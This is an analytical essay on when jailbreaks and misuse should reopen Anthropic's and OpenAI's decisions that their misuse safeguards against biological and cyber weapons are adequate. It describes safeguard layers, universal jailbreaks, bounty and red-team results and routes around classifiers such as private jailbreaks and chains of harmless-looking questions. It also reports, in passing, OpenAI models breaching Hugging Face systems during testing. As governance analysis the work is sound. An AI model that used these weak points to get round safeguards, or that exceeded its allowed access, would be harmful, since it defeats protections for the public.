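# When jailbreaks and misuse reopen the decision that an AI model's safeguards are adequate

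## Background: safeguards, jailbreaks and the decision that safeguards are adequate

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Without safeguards, some of their recent models could help a person make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Before releasing such a model, a developer adds safeguards and records a decision that they are good enough, called an adequacy determination. The decision rests on a claim about how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get past them, and those attempts continue after the release. When one succeeds, the developer has to fix the weakness and may also have to reconsider its decision.

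According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models in 2025 as a precaution, because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons.

### Safety frameworks and the duty they create

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Companies wrote these policies voluntarily, though GovAI says lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

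The developer names a capability in advance, sets a threshold for it, and tests new models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must put certain safeguards in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and the requirement also applies during development.

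The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds by the people the model would help. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Whether safeguards are adequate therefore depends on the attacker, since a classifier that stops a lone graduate may do little against a funded team.

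Anthropic has changed how binding this duty is. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The 2026 text separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers will set the pace. For known chemical and biological weapons, it still plans to keep or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it discloses the change publicly and finds that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

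### Who decides, and on what

OpenAI uses two documents to make this decision. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report describes how the protections work and how staff checked them. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, who decide. OpenAI also commits to reassess the safeguards if new evidence emerges, which could include a new jailbreak.

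Anthropic once used a similar pair of reports. Since February 2026 it has put the assessment in Risk Reports, which cover all its publicly deployed models and are published every three to six months. Internal experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on the risk assessment and any resulting deployment. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The current policy requires an outside review only in limited cases, such as when the Trust requests one.

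So in both companies, the people who judge the safeguards also run the business that sells the model, and they have considerable freedom to decide what counts as adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of OpenAI's 2025 text, objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. That was one reader's tentative view, but the objection matters after a jailbreak. If a developer has never said how confident it needs to be in its safeguards, an outsider will struggle to show that new evidence has reduced confidence below the required level.

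### The layers of a misuse safeguard

Developers do not rely on a single barrier. A typical set of protections against misuse has five parts:

- In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to turn down harmful requests.
- A classifier guard is a separate AI system that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones as they appear.
- For offline monitoring, further AI systems examine conversations afterwards, when they can spend more computing power on each one without keeping the user waiting.
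- Account enforcement means that the developer restricts or bans users who break its rules.
- Under vetted access, the developer checks a customer's trustworthiness and purpose, and then lifts some of the blocks for that customer's legitimate work.

Most of these appear in a plan from October 2024 on the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its policy. A model that was cheap to run would scan traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. In another layer, staff would respond to jailbreaks that had already got through by retraining the classifiers against the new pattern and, if they could not patch it at once, changing the model's instructions in the meantime. Anthropic therefore expected, before it switched the system on, that some jailbreaks would succeed, and any later claim it made about the safeguards had to allow for a few.

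This layering is usually called defence in depth. If two layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But if the same jailbreak trick works on both layers, their failures are no longer independent, and the second layer adds little protection.

Attackers can also get past safeguards by trying repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time, based on figures that developers published for major models up to mid-2025. A success rate of only about 7% per try would produce that result if every try had the same independent chance of success. The figures come from tests of prompt injection, in which the attacker feeds the model specially designed inputs. They show that persistent attackers can often bypass ordinary safeguards, but they are little evidence about ASL-3 because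 they do not measure the stronger guards that developers have built around biological weapons.

### The vocabulary, with one example

Suppose a developer has a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen, and the work involves twenty hard questions. The safeguards block all twenty.

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If the graduate rephrases one of the twenty questions until the model answers it, that is a jailbreak, but the other nineteen remain unanswered. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that gets answers to most harmful requests in a domain. It gets the graduate answers to eighteen of the twenty questions, and anyone who learns the technique can do the same. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it explained that universal jailbreaks mattered more to it than theft of the model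 because the danger it had in mind involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely to give them that access.

Uplift is how much a model's help raises a person's ability to cause harm beyond the other tools available to them. Take invented figures. Of 10,000 graduates who attempt the project, 1 succeeds with textbooks and a search engine, and 21 succeed with the unguarded model. The uplift is 20 extra successes per 10,000. Safeguards reduce it to the share of people who can get past them:

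remaining uplift = (share who get past the safeguards) × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

If 1 graduate in 100 can find a bypass, the remaining uplift is 0.2 per 10,000. If somebody posts a universal jailbreak and half of the graduates use it before the developer blocks it, the remaining uplift is 10 per 10,000. The formula assumes that people who are good at jailbreaks are no better than others in a laboratory, which may well be wrong. A jailbreak that produces only information already in textbooks gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks striking.

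A safety case is a structured argument, made up of claims and backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In the example, the main claim might be that the release does not make it significantly more likely that a lone graduate causes mass harm. This claim rests on a safeguard claim that getting useful help out of the model takes more time and skill than such a person has. The evidence might be that hired testers spent 2,000 hours trying to get such help without finding a universal jailbreak.

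A defeater is evidence or a reason that shows a claim in a safety case to be false or unsupported. If an amateur finds a universal jailbreak over a weekend, the safeguard claim looks false. If the testers turn out to have worked on a different version of the classifier guard, the claim may still be true, but the developer no longer has grounds for it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has presented every adequacy determination as a full safety case. Anthropic took inspiration from safety cases when it redesigned its process in 2024, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out its argument about misaligned models as a series of numbered claims. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes such cases as an aspiration and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. That paper covers the training of models,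 not misuse by customers. Working out which claim a jailbreak defeats therefore partly means reconstructing an argument that the developer left implicit.

### Dangerous model, or weak safeguards?

New evidence after release can reopen two separate questions. The first is whether the model would be dangerous in a malicious user's hands if it had no safeguards. The second is whether its safeguards work. Jailbreaks are mainly evidence about the second.

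In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its Critical capability level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. OpenAI had not discovered a hole in any safeguard, but the finding raised the standard that the safeguards had to meet, so protections that sufficed for a High model might no longer suffice.

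A jailbreak shows that someone can reach abilities the model already had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on AI legislation, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that whether anyone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. Anthropic also warns investors about capabilities and safeguards separately. The prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), gives no assurance that the company will correctly identify which capabilities need restriction, and none that its safeguards will prove adequate or that nobody will circumvent its constraints.

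A single jailbreak can bear on both the judgment about safeguards and the capability assessment. If it produces answers more useful to an attacker than anything the developer saw in its tests, the capability assessment was also wrong. Experts may instead find errors in the answers that would ruin the attacker's project, in which case the jailbreak did bypass the safeguards but gave little uplift.

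### Bypass and misuse

A jailbreak and an act of misuse can occur together or separately, though people often treat them as the same event. They bear differently on the claim that a model's safeguards are adequate.

A bug bounty produces bypasses without misuse. The developer pays outsiders who find and report a way through the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports hundreds of participants in its own programme. In the example, a tester gets eighteen answers, reports the technique and makes nothing with them, so nobody is harmed. The developer still learns that a bypass exists and roughly how much effort it took to find, and both facts belong in the argument about whether the safeguards are adequate.

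Misuse with no bypass happens when the safeguards work as built and someone does harm anyway. The graduate might ask only questions that the classifier guard allows because students ask them every day, or a customer with vetted access might abuse the exemption. In such cases the developer drew the line between allowed and blocked questions in the wrong place or trusted the wrong person, so retraining the classifier against known jailbreaks would not help. This kind of misuse can also make the main claim of the safety case false.

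In misuse through a bypass, the graduate uses the posted technique for the project. The whole arrangement exists to prevent this, and a confirmed case would weigh more than a tester's report. Such misuse is also the hardest event to observe, because the developer learns of it only if monitoring catches it or the harm comes to light. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

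### The documents and their dates

Both companies have revised their frameworks repeatedly, and a given adequacy determination makes sense only against the version in force at the time.

- September 2023: Anthropic published version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI (2023) introduced a first, beta version of the Preparedness Framework.
- October 2024: Anthropic's version 2.0 replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 controls with standards that the safeguards had to meet, and introduced Safeguards Reports. Two smaller revisions followed in March and May 2025.
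- April 2025: OpenAI issued version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with its own Safeguards Reports.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework, and introduced the Risk Reports.
- July 2026: Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on the 8th, after three lesser updates in the spring. It appears still to be in force in December 2026.
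- August 2026: OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to evolve the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called a rewrite. OpenAI's own models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in July, and Astra was approaching the Critical level. Customers and jailbreaks had little to do with the decision. The new framework is meant to connect safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new safety reviews at each stage, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by early December. Version 2, from April 2025, is therefore still the relevant text for misuse of a released model.

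## What Anthropic claims under the ASL-3 deployment standard

Anthropic first turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a person with a basic technical background build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, but it had not established that the model could do so. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore presents the protections as a precaution, and Anthropic kept the option of turning them off if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

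ASL-3 has two standards. The security standard concerns theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The deployment standard concerns misuse by the model's users, and it is the one that jailbreaks call into question.

### The wording and the seven criteria

The text in force at the time was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under it, Anthropic had to evaluate whether its measures made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show this, it had to satisfy seven criteria:

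- Threat modelling: Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which an attacker could misuse the system catastrophically, and revises the map when necessary.
- Defence in depth: it protects the model with several layers of safeguards.
- Red-teaming: testers play the part of attackers, and their results show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help on a consistent basis.
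- Rapid remediation: Anthropic shows that it will find and fix bypasses promptly enough to stop the system from meaningfully adding to an attacker's abilities.
- Monitoring: it specifies in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and defines a process for reviewing the system's performance "on a reasonable cadence".
- Trusted users: it decides when vetted customers may have reduced safeguards, and shows that other controls give equivalent assurance.
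- Third-party environments: it documents how the model meets the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

A jailbreak shows that Anthropic fails the red-teaming criterion only if it meets several conditions. An attacker with realistic access and resources must be able to get the information consistently from a generally accessible system, so extracting one alarming answer is not enough. The information must also greatly increase the ability to cause catastrophic harm compared with other available tools.

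Anthropic set no minimum number of testing hours and no pass mark. In a footnote, it explained that a sensible pass mark depends on factors such as how well it monitors use and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. A developer that fixes jailbreaks slowly would therefore need a classifier that is harder to break. Anthropic added that a model might be unable to pass if the company released its weights or let untrusted users retrain it without moderation, because either would make the safeguards easy to remove.

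The rapid-remediation criterion requires Anthropic to fix compromises soon enough to prevent a meaningful increase in danger, but it sets no deadline in days. A jailbreak that Anthropic finds and closes within a day is compatible with the standard, but one that circulates for months probably isn't. The criterion covers "any compromises", including private bypasses that nobody has reported, about which Anthropic can have little direct evidence.

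Monitoring is the criterion that matters most for deciding when to reassess safeguards. In a hypothetical case, a developer might state beforehand that no public universal jailbreak should survive for more than a week. If one then survived for a month, outsiders could point out that the limit had been broken, and the developer could not quietly loosen it afterward.

Under this version of the policy, Anthropic had to restrict deployment if it could not show that it met the standard. It could first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking responses, using a less capable model for the dangerous subject, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If those did not suffice, it would replace the model with a less capable one until it could meet the standard. It also committed to preparing and rehearsing procedures for severe jailbreaks, including restricting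 access in an emergency. It had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

### "Significant obstacles" in place of a number

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company understood the standard and why it thought it had met it. Anthropic declined to set a precise target for robustness. Nobody has solid statistics on weapons built with the help of AI, so it did not think it could confidently state the probability of a catastrophe or the damage to expect. Instead, it aimed to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths.

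The circumstances in which Anthropic made the commitment partly explain this reading. Universal jailbreaks for AI models were then widely available, and almost anyone could use them. Anthropic writes that it committed to ending that situation and has succeeded, because attackers now find it significantly harder to develop or obtain a universal jailbreak for the protected models.

Anthropic acknowledges that the standard could be read as requiring protection against every path to harm, including very unlikely ones, or as requiring safeguards that are 100% effective on the paths they cover. It rejects both readings because the policy never says the standard is that strict, and because the criteria on remediation and monitoring allow for defences that come under challenge. It also argues that the policy's general principle of proportional and iterative risk management rules out extreme restrictions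 whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

The argument against requiring perfection is convincing, but it does not establish that "significant obstacles" is enough. Many standards fall between the two, such as a minimum number of hours that skilled testers must need to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's objection to numbers concerns the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. That objection does not apply to hours of testing, which Anthropic reports in the same document. Anthropic's chosen comparison is also easy to meet, because its baseline is a time when public jailbreaks worked for nearly everyone.

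The outside critic who complained that OpenAI's framework gives no level of assurance could make the same complaint here. Anthropic's later experience partly supports its caution. When it rewrote its policy in 2026, Anthropic reported that the capability levels it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. But those levels described what a model can do, and a developer can test resistance to jailbreaks more directly.

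### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic built its threat model with help from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These experts described the relevant weapons work as demanding and prone to failure, often with one or more steps where a project can get stuck. Anthropic concluded that a non-expert would need substantial help over weeks or months and would have to query the model dozens of times.

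That conclusion shapes the whole defence. An attacker of this kind needs a jailbreak that works on one question after another without greatly reducing the quality of the answers. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak" and adds that effectiveness and universality are both matters of degree.

The protections are not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic also provisionally excluded from its threat model attackers who quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out without further help from it. Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely this is, but it believes that anyone who spends months on such a project would gain far more from repeated advice.

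Anthropic states that the classifier guards initially covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 deployment standard applied to all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Someone who got chemical-weapons advice from Claude Opus 4 at its release would not have had to get past those classifiers.

The documents also measure harm against different baselines. The policy's red-teaming criterion compares the model with other available tools, while the Safeguards Report compares it with the tools attackers had in 2023. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. A jailbreak of Claude would then add little harm by the policy's measure, because attackers could get similar help elsewhere, but it would be as serious as before by the 2023 measure.

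### The argument in five premises

Put in order, Anthropic's case that its safeguards suffice has five premises:

1. Universal jailbreaks are hard to find.
2. The ones that people do find usually weaken the model's answers.
3. Anthropic notices them.
4. Anthropic closes them in time.
5. Other routes to harm are less likely.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 support Anthropic's forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will generally be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. A jailbreak is "publicly known" if a person can readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". Premise 2 is a reason to expect less danger on the days when such a jailbreak is available, and premise 5 covers attackers who do not rely on a public one.

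A simple formula, which is not Anthropic's own, shows how these premises depend on each other. If the periods do not overlap, then:

share of days with a public jailbreak = new public jailbreaks per day × (days to notice + days to close)

Suppose Anthropic notices each jailbreak at once and takes ten days to close it, the upper end of what it calls rapid response. A jailbreak would then be available on 20% of days if a new one appeared every 50 days, and on 10% if one appeared every 100 days. Anthropic allows weeks to months for attacks that require a new kind of defence. A single jailbreak that stayed open for 60 days would take up 16% of a year. The forecast could therefore still hold with about seven jailbreaks a year that each took ten days to close, or narrowly hold with one that took 60 days.

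The forecast also doesn't specify how the days are distributed. An average of one day in five over a year could mean scattered single days or 73 days in a row. The unbroken stretch would be much more useful to an attacker who needs help over several weeks. Scattered days might still be enough for someone who saves up questions and asks them all when a jailbreak appears, unless each question depends on the result of the previous laboratory step.

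### The evidence for each premise

Premise 1 has the most support from testing. In a public challenge, only four of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on a first question went on to do so on all eight, and in an earlier test with invited participants, nobody found a universal jailbreak. But both tests used earlier classifiers. Anthropic deployed smaller ones that were meant to block fewer innocent requests, and it says they might be less robust for these reasons.

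Anthropic replayed attacks from earlier testing against the classifiers it was about to release. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of the attacks, compared with 93.1% for a predecessor that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This is good evidence that they block old attacks, though weaker evidence that they would block new ones. Before the release, the bug bounty and other testing also turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, all of which Anthropic says it could fix.

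Anthropic also argues that fewer people have a reason to look for a jailbreak, because its classifiers block only a few subjects and people with legitimate work in those subjects can apply for an exemption. This may well reduce the number of jailbreak techniques in circulation, but it doesn't discourage the attacker in the threat model.

Newer evidence complicates premise 1. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that an automated system had equalled or beaten the best human bounty entry in every comparison it ran against its biology classifiers. The system needed one or two days, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. The comparisons were made question by question, so they do not count universal jailbreaks. Anthropic can now find weaknesses sooner, but if attackers can build similar tools, the hours a skilled human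 needs will be a weaker measure of how hard the safeguards are to break.

For premise 2, Anthropic compared jailbroken answers from the public challenge with answers from a model that had no safeguards. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained less of the detail an attacker would need. Participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so a patient attacker might have obtained more. In a small trial, novices using one jailbreak planned no better than novices with only the internet, but Anthropic warns against assuming the same of every jailbreak. It also concedes that it often cannot tell whether the loss of quality is large enough to matter.

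Anthropic supports Premise 3 mainly by describing its arrangements for catching bypasses: the bug bounty, offline monitoring, its own continued testing, and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. It gives no figure for the share of bypasses that these arrangements catch. The Safeguards Report describes a plan for a sensible test but gives no result. Anthropic would run its monitoring on the bounty traffic, where it knows people are attacking, and see how many of the attackers the monitoring identified.

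Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) provides some later evidence. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven subjects. The cases prove that Anthropic's staff notice some misuse, but the report can't be used to estimate the proportion they miss because it includes only people they caught.

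Anthropic supports premise 4 with an experiment. It divided its records of past attacks by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older ones, and tested it on the newer ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions. Retraining took less than an hour, though Anthropic says putting a new classifier into service can add days. It expects some future attacks to get around this kind of retraining entirely, and those attacks would weaken its forecast the most.

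Premise 5 covers six other routes. An attacker might:

- find a universal jailbreak and keep it private;
- obtain a private one from somebody else, for instance on a black market;
- abuse a trusted customer's exemption, or steal that customer's access;
- steal the model's weights;
- use a copy that another thief has stolen and distributed;
- piece together help from questions that look harmless.

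Anthropic considers each of these unlikely, mostly by reasoning. It argues that an attacker with a private jailbreak would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters, researchers and hobbyists looking for the same thing, and that a seller would have to find buyers who want to use the technique and would never report it, even for the reward. These arguments are plausible as long as other people do rediscover private jailbreaks and Anthropic hears about it, so they depend on premise 3. On harmless-looking questions, Anthropic replies that it designed its classifiers to block such attempts, but that reply includes no measurement of how well they do so.

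Anthropic's argument only partly covers brief help from the model and unfamiliar types of weapon. Anthropic says its protection against these is lower, and it reads the standard as not requiring strong assurance there.

### What would make Anthropic look again

The last part of the Safeguards Report deals with re-review. Anthropic undertook to watch for changes in seven areas:

- the threat model, for example how long an attacker needs access to the model;
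- whether deployed models still have all their safeguards;
- whether the safeguards perform consistently across products;
- whether highly effective universal jailbreaks are publicly available;
- whether access controls still work, including any leaks of credentials from exempted customers;
- whether the classifiers cover all the subjects of concern;
- whether the bounty still pays enough compared with what a jailbreak is worth elsewhere.

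If Anthropic learns of a change that could materially affect the strength of its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer must also consider all seven areas before Anthropic deploys a significantly different model, puts a model into a new kind of product, or offers a form of access that makes the safeguards harder to enforce. Anthropic also promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

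This goes further than a duty to repair, because closing one jailbreak may leave premise 1 in doubt, and the 30-day investigation is supposed to address that doubt. But the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge what counts as meaningful and material, and Anthropic's list gives no numbers to guide the judgment. The possible responses include extra layers of defence, more powerful classifiers and larger rewards, which Anthropic calls illustrations, not commitments. They do not include withdrawing the model, although the policy itself provided for that.

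The monitoring criterion calls for evidence specified in advance. Anthropic presents the seven areas it will monitor as its way of meeting the criterion, but does not specify what it would have to find in them. The closest it comes to a limit is the forecast of one day in five to ten. If public jailbreaks turn out to be far more frequent, Anthropic thinks it very likely that it would notice and consider costly remedies, but it does not say that its determination would then lapse. The public document is a redacted version of an internal one, so the company may have a numerical range, but it does not appear to have published one.

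### What the 2026 policy kept and dropped

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, about three months before the first annual re-approval would have been due. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits the safeguards assessment section that contained the seven criteria. The four smaller updates up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) did not restore it.

| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
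|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | Show that the safeguards are robust to persistent attempts at misuse | Maintain or improve the existing ASL-3 protections |
| Criteria | Seven | No criteria, but a list of measures to keep |
| Evidence specified in advance | Required | Not required |
| Regular review | Re-approval at least once a year | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| If the argument weakens | Investigation and corrective action within 30 days | No fixed period for jailbreaks |
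| If the argument fails | Restrict deployment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide |

Anthropic plans to keep the measures themselves, including access controls, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence. It also plans to keep classifier guards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden uses. That minimum dates from 2025, so if attackers improve and the classifiers stay equally robust, jailbreaks become easier to find even though Anthropic is keeping its promise.

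The old claim about results now appears in weaker forms. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to meet the goal of being robust to persistent attempts at misuse. It says it can maintain the rigour of its protections but cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The industry-wide recommendations call for a strong case that safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent" through jailbreaks. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. The word "sustainably" suggests that a bypass that Anthropic closes within days would not count against it.

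Anthropic has moved its argument that the safeguards are sufficient into its Risk Reports. It describes the 2025 Safeguards Report as a "proto-Risk Report" that was useful internally and for informing the public. A 2026 Risk Report has a similar structure. It first covers publicly known universal jailbreaks, including evidence about how available they are and how Anthropic remedies them, and then covers the other routes.

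Moving the argument there brought improvements. Anthropic publishes its reasoning more often, and it must state how much risk remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also follow the practices it has described or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next Risk Report.

But a jailbreak does not by itself trigger an early update. The policy requires one for models that are significantly more capable or that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each Risk Report may also omit events from the 30 days before its publication, so Anthropic could take about seven months to publish an account of a serious bypass and still comply with the policy.

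In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog commentary, thezvi identifies flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle and objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic has an answer on flexibility, since it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future capability levels. It is less clear why this should apply to ASL-3, which Anthropic says it managed to implement at reasonable cost.

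### What the 2026 documents report about failures

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which were suspended later that month, Anthropic concludes that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This claim concerns hacking rather than biological weapons, but like premise 1, it describes how hard a bypass is, so a single success does not contradict it.

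Safeguards can also change without an attack. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months while it developed a more precise one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to let more harmless work through, while still requiring it to resist jailbreaks. Tests of the broad classifier do not show whether the narrower one is adequate, so a change like this calls for another review, just as a jailbreak might.

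The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a failure that required no jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers were missing from those chats for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. After finding it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

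In 2025, Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and harmful answers got through, it would treat that period as somewhat like one with a universal jailbreak available, only worse. It expected such events to be rare. The 2026 gap affected contractors, not the general public, so it does not show that public jailbreaks were more common than Anthropic had forecast.

The eleven-month gap in classifier guards on contractors' chats weakens premise 3. Anthropic had promised to keep an inventory of whether its deployed models still had these guards. Either the inventory covered the contractors' chats and failed to show the gap, or it left out a very large amount of use. Missing classifiers should be easier to notice than a jailbreak, which an attacker has reason to hide.

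In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an outside review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time. Without such a review, outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's own account of how the gap arose and how much it mattered.

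## What OpenAI claims in its Safeguards Reports

In a footnote to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its Safeguards Reports and the reports they are paired with parallel the pair in Anthropic's policy. But in 2025 Anthropic used its reports to support the claim that its safeguards would withstand persistent attack, whereas OpenAI uses its own to support the claim that the risk remaining after its safeguards is small enough.

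### "Sufficiently minimize"

Before OpenAI releases a High model, it must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A jailbreak that helps someone commit ordinary fraud therefore does not affect the claim that OpenAI has met this requirement, although OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms.

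In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The outside critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this definition could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

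The word "sufficiently" has the same problem. In the invented example of the 10,000 graduates, safeguards cut the uplift from 20 extra successes to 0.2. OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable remaining risk, so an outsider can't tell whether 0.2, or even 2, would be low enough. The critic objects that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability, so the phrase is uninformative. That objection is fair if the phrase is taken alone, which makes the evidence and procedure behind it more important.

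The standard for Critical capability is even less settled. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but version 2 was still in place when Astra reached it for cybersecurity in September 2026. OpenAI covered the safeguards required for critical capabilities in *Path to Astra*, the web post announcing the designation. Version 2 gives examples of evidence only for High capability, so anyone judging a jailbreak of Astra's cybersecurity safeguards has to look outside the framework for the standard.

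### What goes into a report

Staff begin by listing the plausible ways in which a planned release could lead to severe harm. They choose safeguards against each one. For every safeguard, they then choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", which is the level it has to reach. OpenAI expects the finished Safeguards Report to include:

- the ways in which severe harm could happen, each matched to its safeguards and security controls;
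- details of how effective those safeguards are;
- an assessment of the risk that remains;
- any notable limitations of this information.

The efficacy threshold could be very useful after a jailbreak. Suppose staff had written that a skilled tester should need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and an outsider found one in 20 hours. The jailbreak would contradict a number OpenAI had chosen in advance. But OpenAI gives no example of such a number in the framework and does not commit to publishing the ones it uses.

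OpenAI also expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested and to need little new testing. This saves work, but one bypass of a shared classifier guard can weaken the argument that several models' safeguards are adequate. The framework has no rule for reopening all the reports that rely on the same safeguard.

A release needs a new assessment if OpenAI changes the conditions of release so much that the old report no longer reasonably applies, for example by publishing the model's weights or letting customers retrain it. A jailbreak changes what users can do without OpenAI changing those conditions, so it falls under a separate, vaguer commitment to reassess.

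### Three claims and the evidence for them

OpenAI offers three kinds of claim about malicious users, with examples of evidence for each.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence OpenAI might use |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks | Red-teaming results relative to the resources spent; how common jailbreaks were in past releases; results from bounties and jailbreak benchmarks |
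| Usage monitoring | If the model does help, OpenAI stops or catches the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Accuracy of detection; speed of human enforcement; time to patch a new known jailbreak; how many accounts testers can create undetected |
| Trust-based access | The people with access will not use it to cause severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |

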